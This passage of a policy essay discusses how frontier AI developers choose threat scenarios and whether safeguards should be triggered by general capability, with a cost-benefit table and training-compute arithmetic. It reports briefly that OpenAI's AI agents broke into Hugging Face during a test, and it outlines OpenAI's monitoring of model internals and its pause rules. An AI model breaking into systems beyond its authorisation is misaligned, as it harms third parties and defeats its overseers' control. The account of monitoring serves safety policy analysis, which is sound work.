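Both tests cover only biology. Testers could run the same kind of exercise across fields, with a chemist, a security specialist and an engineer working together on open-ended prompts. The specialists would be more likely to notice a dangerous combination of skills that each would miss alone.

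### What four scenarios can cover

OpenAI is also preparing for a model that reaches the Critical level in biology. It is developing "four representative scenarios" to guide its threat modelling and safeguards, according to a passage that thezvi quotes.

Whether four is enough depends on what they have to represent. OpenAI's definition of Critical in biology has two routes, through an expert or through the model working alone. If an analyst also distinguishes three kinds of actor, four pathways and three kinds of target, there are 2 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 72 combinations.

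Four scenarios can include every actor, route, pathway and target at least once. This may be enough to discover that a company has no safeguard against one of the pathways. But four scenarios can include only four of the 12 possible pairs of actor and pathway, so the analyst will probably miss a safeguard that fails only when, say, a state uses a front company. Covering every pair would take at least 12 scenarios.

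OpenAI can test more with four scenarios by choosing ones that different safeguards would stop. If all four involved someone asking a chatbot for help, they would all test the same filters. If one instead involved a thief copying the model's weights and another a customer with a convincing false identity, the set would also test security and customer checks. WHO does something similar when it picks one pathogen to represent a whole family.

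No set of four scenarios can cover a pathway that the analyst hasn't thought of, and these four cover only one field. The biology and cybersecurity teams might both overlook an attacker who uses a model's hacking skill to steal unpublished research. Calling the scenarios "representative" could also mislead later readers. People tend to assume that a short list is nearly complete, and in two years the staff who use these scenarios may not know what was left out.

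### Safeguards triggered by general capability

A developer could avoid some of these problems by tying safeguards to a model's overall capability. Once the model's score on a broad measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index passed a set level, the safeguards would apply in every field, including those nobody had listed.

Regulators and companies already have some rules that apply regardless of the field in which a model might cause harm. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Anthropic's duty to revisit its Risk Report depends on whether a model is more capable.

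OpenAI adopted a general trigger of this kind in 2026, after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that July. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol, its main model at the time. Software checks the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The monitoring increases the computing needed for the work it covers by an estimated 20%.

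This rule applies equally whether the model is working on biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI also has a rule that depends on a single field. When it concluded in August that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, it extended the monitoring to all of that model's work with tools.

If Anthropic is right that Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general gains, a general trigger would have put safeguards in place before anyone had measured that skill.

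The main objection to a trigger based on general capability is that many very capable models would turn out to be harmless. Suppose developers release 120 models in a year, 100 general-purpose and 20 specialised, and 12 of the 120 have a dangerous skill that is on nobody's list. The trigger applies to the 30 most capable general-purpose models.

| Models | Dangerous unlisted skill | No such skill |
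|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, above the trigger | 8 | 22 |
| General-purpose, below the trigger | 2 | 68 |
| Specialised | 2 | 18 |

The trigger catches 8 of the 12 dangerous models, whereas thresholds for listed fields would catch them only by chance. It also puts safeguards on 22 models that don't need them. If a safeguard costs *c* for each model and prevents harm worth *H* in each dangerous one, it is worth having when 8*H* is greater than 30*c*, or when *c* is less than about 27% of *H*. Monitoring might meet that condition, but keeping a model from the public for a year probably wouldn't, since it would also deprive doctors, programmers and defenders of 22 useful models.

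Nobody knows the real numbers, but the calculation suggests which safeguards should depend on a model's general capability and which on tests in a particular field. Developers can reasonably apply general safeguards that are easy to adopt, such as monitoring, protecting model weights and open-ended testing, to every model above some level of capability. They have better grounds for burdensome or narrow safeguards, such as refusing a whole class of biology questions, once a test in that field shows a danger. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes another general safeguard: the company now believes it should train its frontier models without live internet access, which limits the damage they could do during training, regardless of the field they are skilled in.

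The other objection, which concerns the bottom row of the table, is that a general trigger is almost bound to miss specialised models. One example is Evo 2, which analyses and generates DNA sequences. A common rule of thumb estimates the calculations needed for training as six times the number of parameters times the amount of data. For the largest version of Evo 2, that is 6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion, or about 2.2 × 10²⁴, less than a quarter of the threshold in the AI Act. A much bigger successor could pass that threshold and still not be covered, because the Code applies only to general-purpose models.

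Lowering the threshold for regulation wouldn't help much, because it would cover many harmless chatbots before it reached the small drug-design models that worry chemists. Regulators would do better to judge specialised models by what they can design and who can download them.
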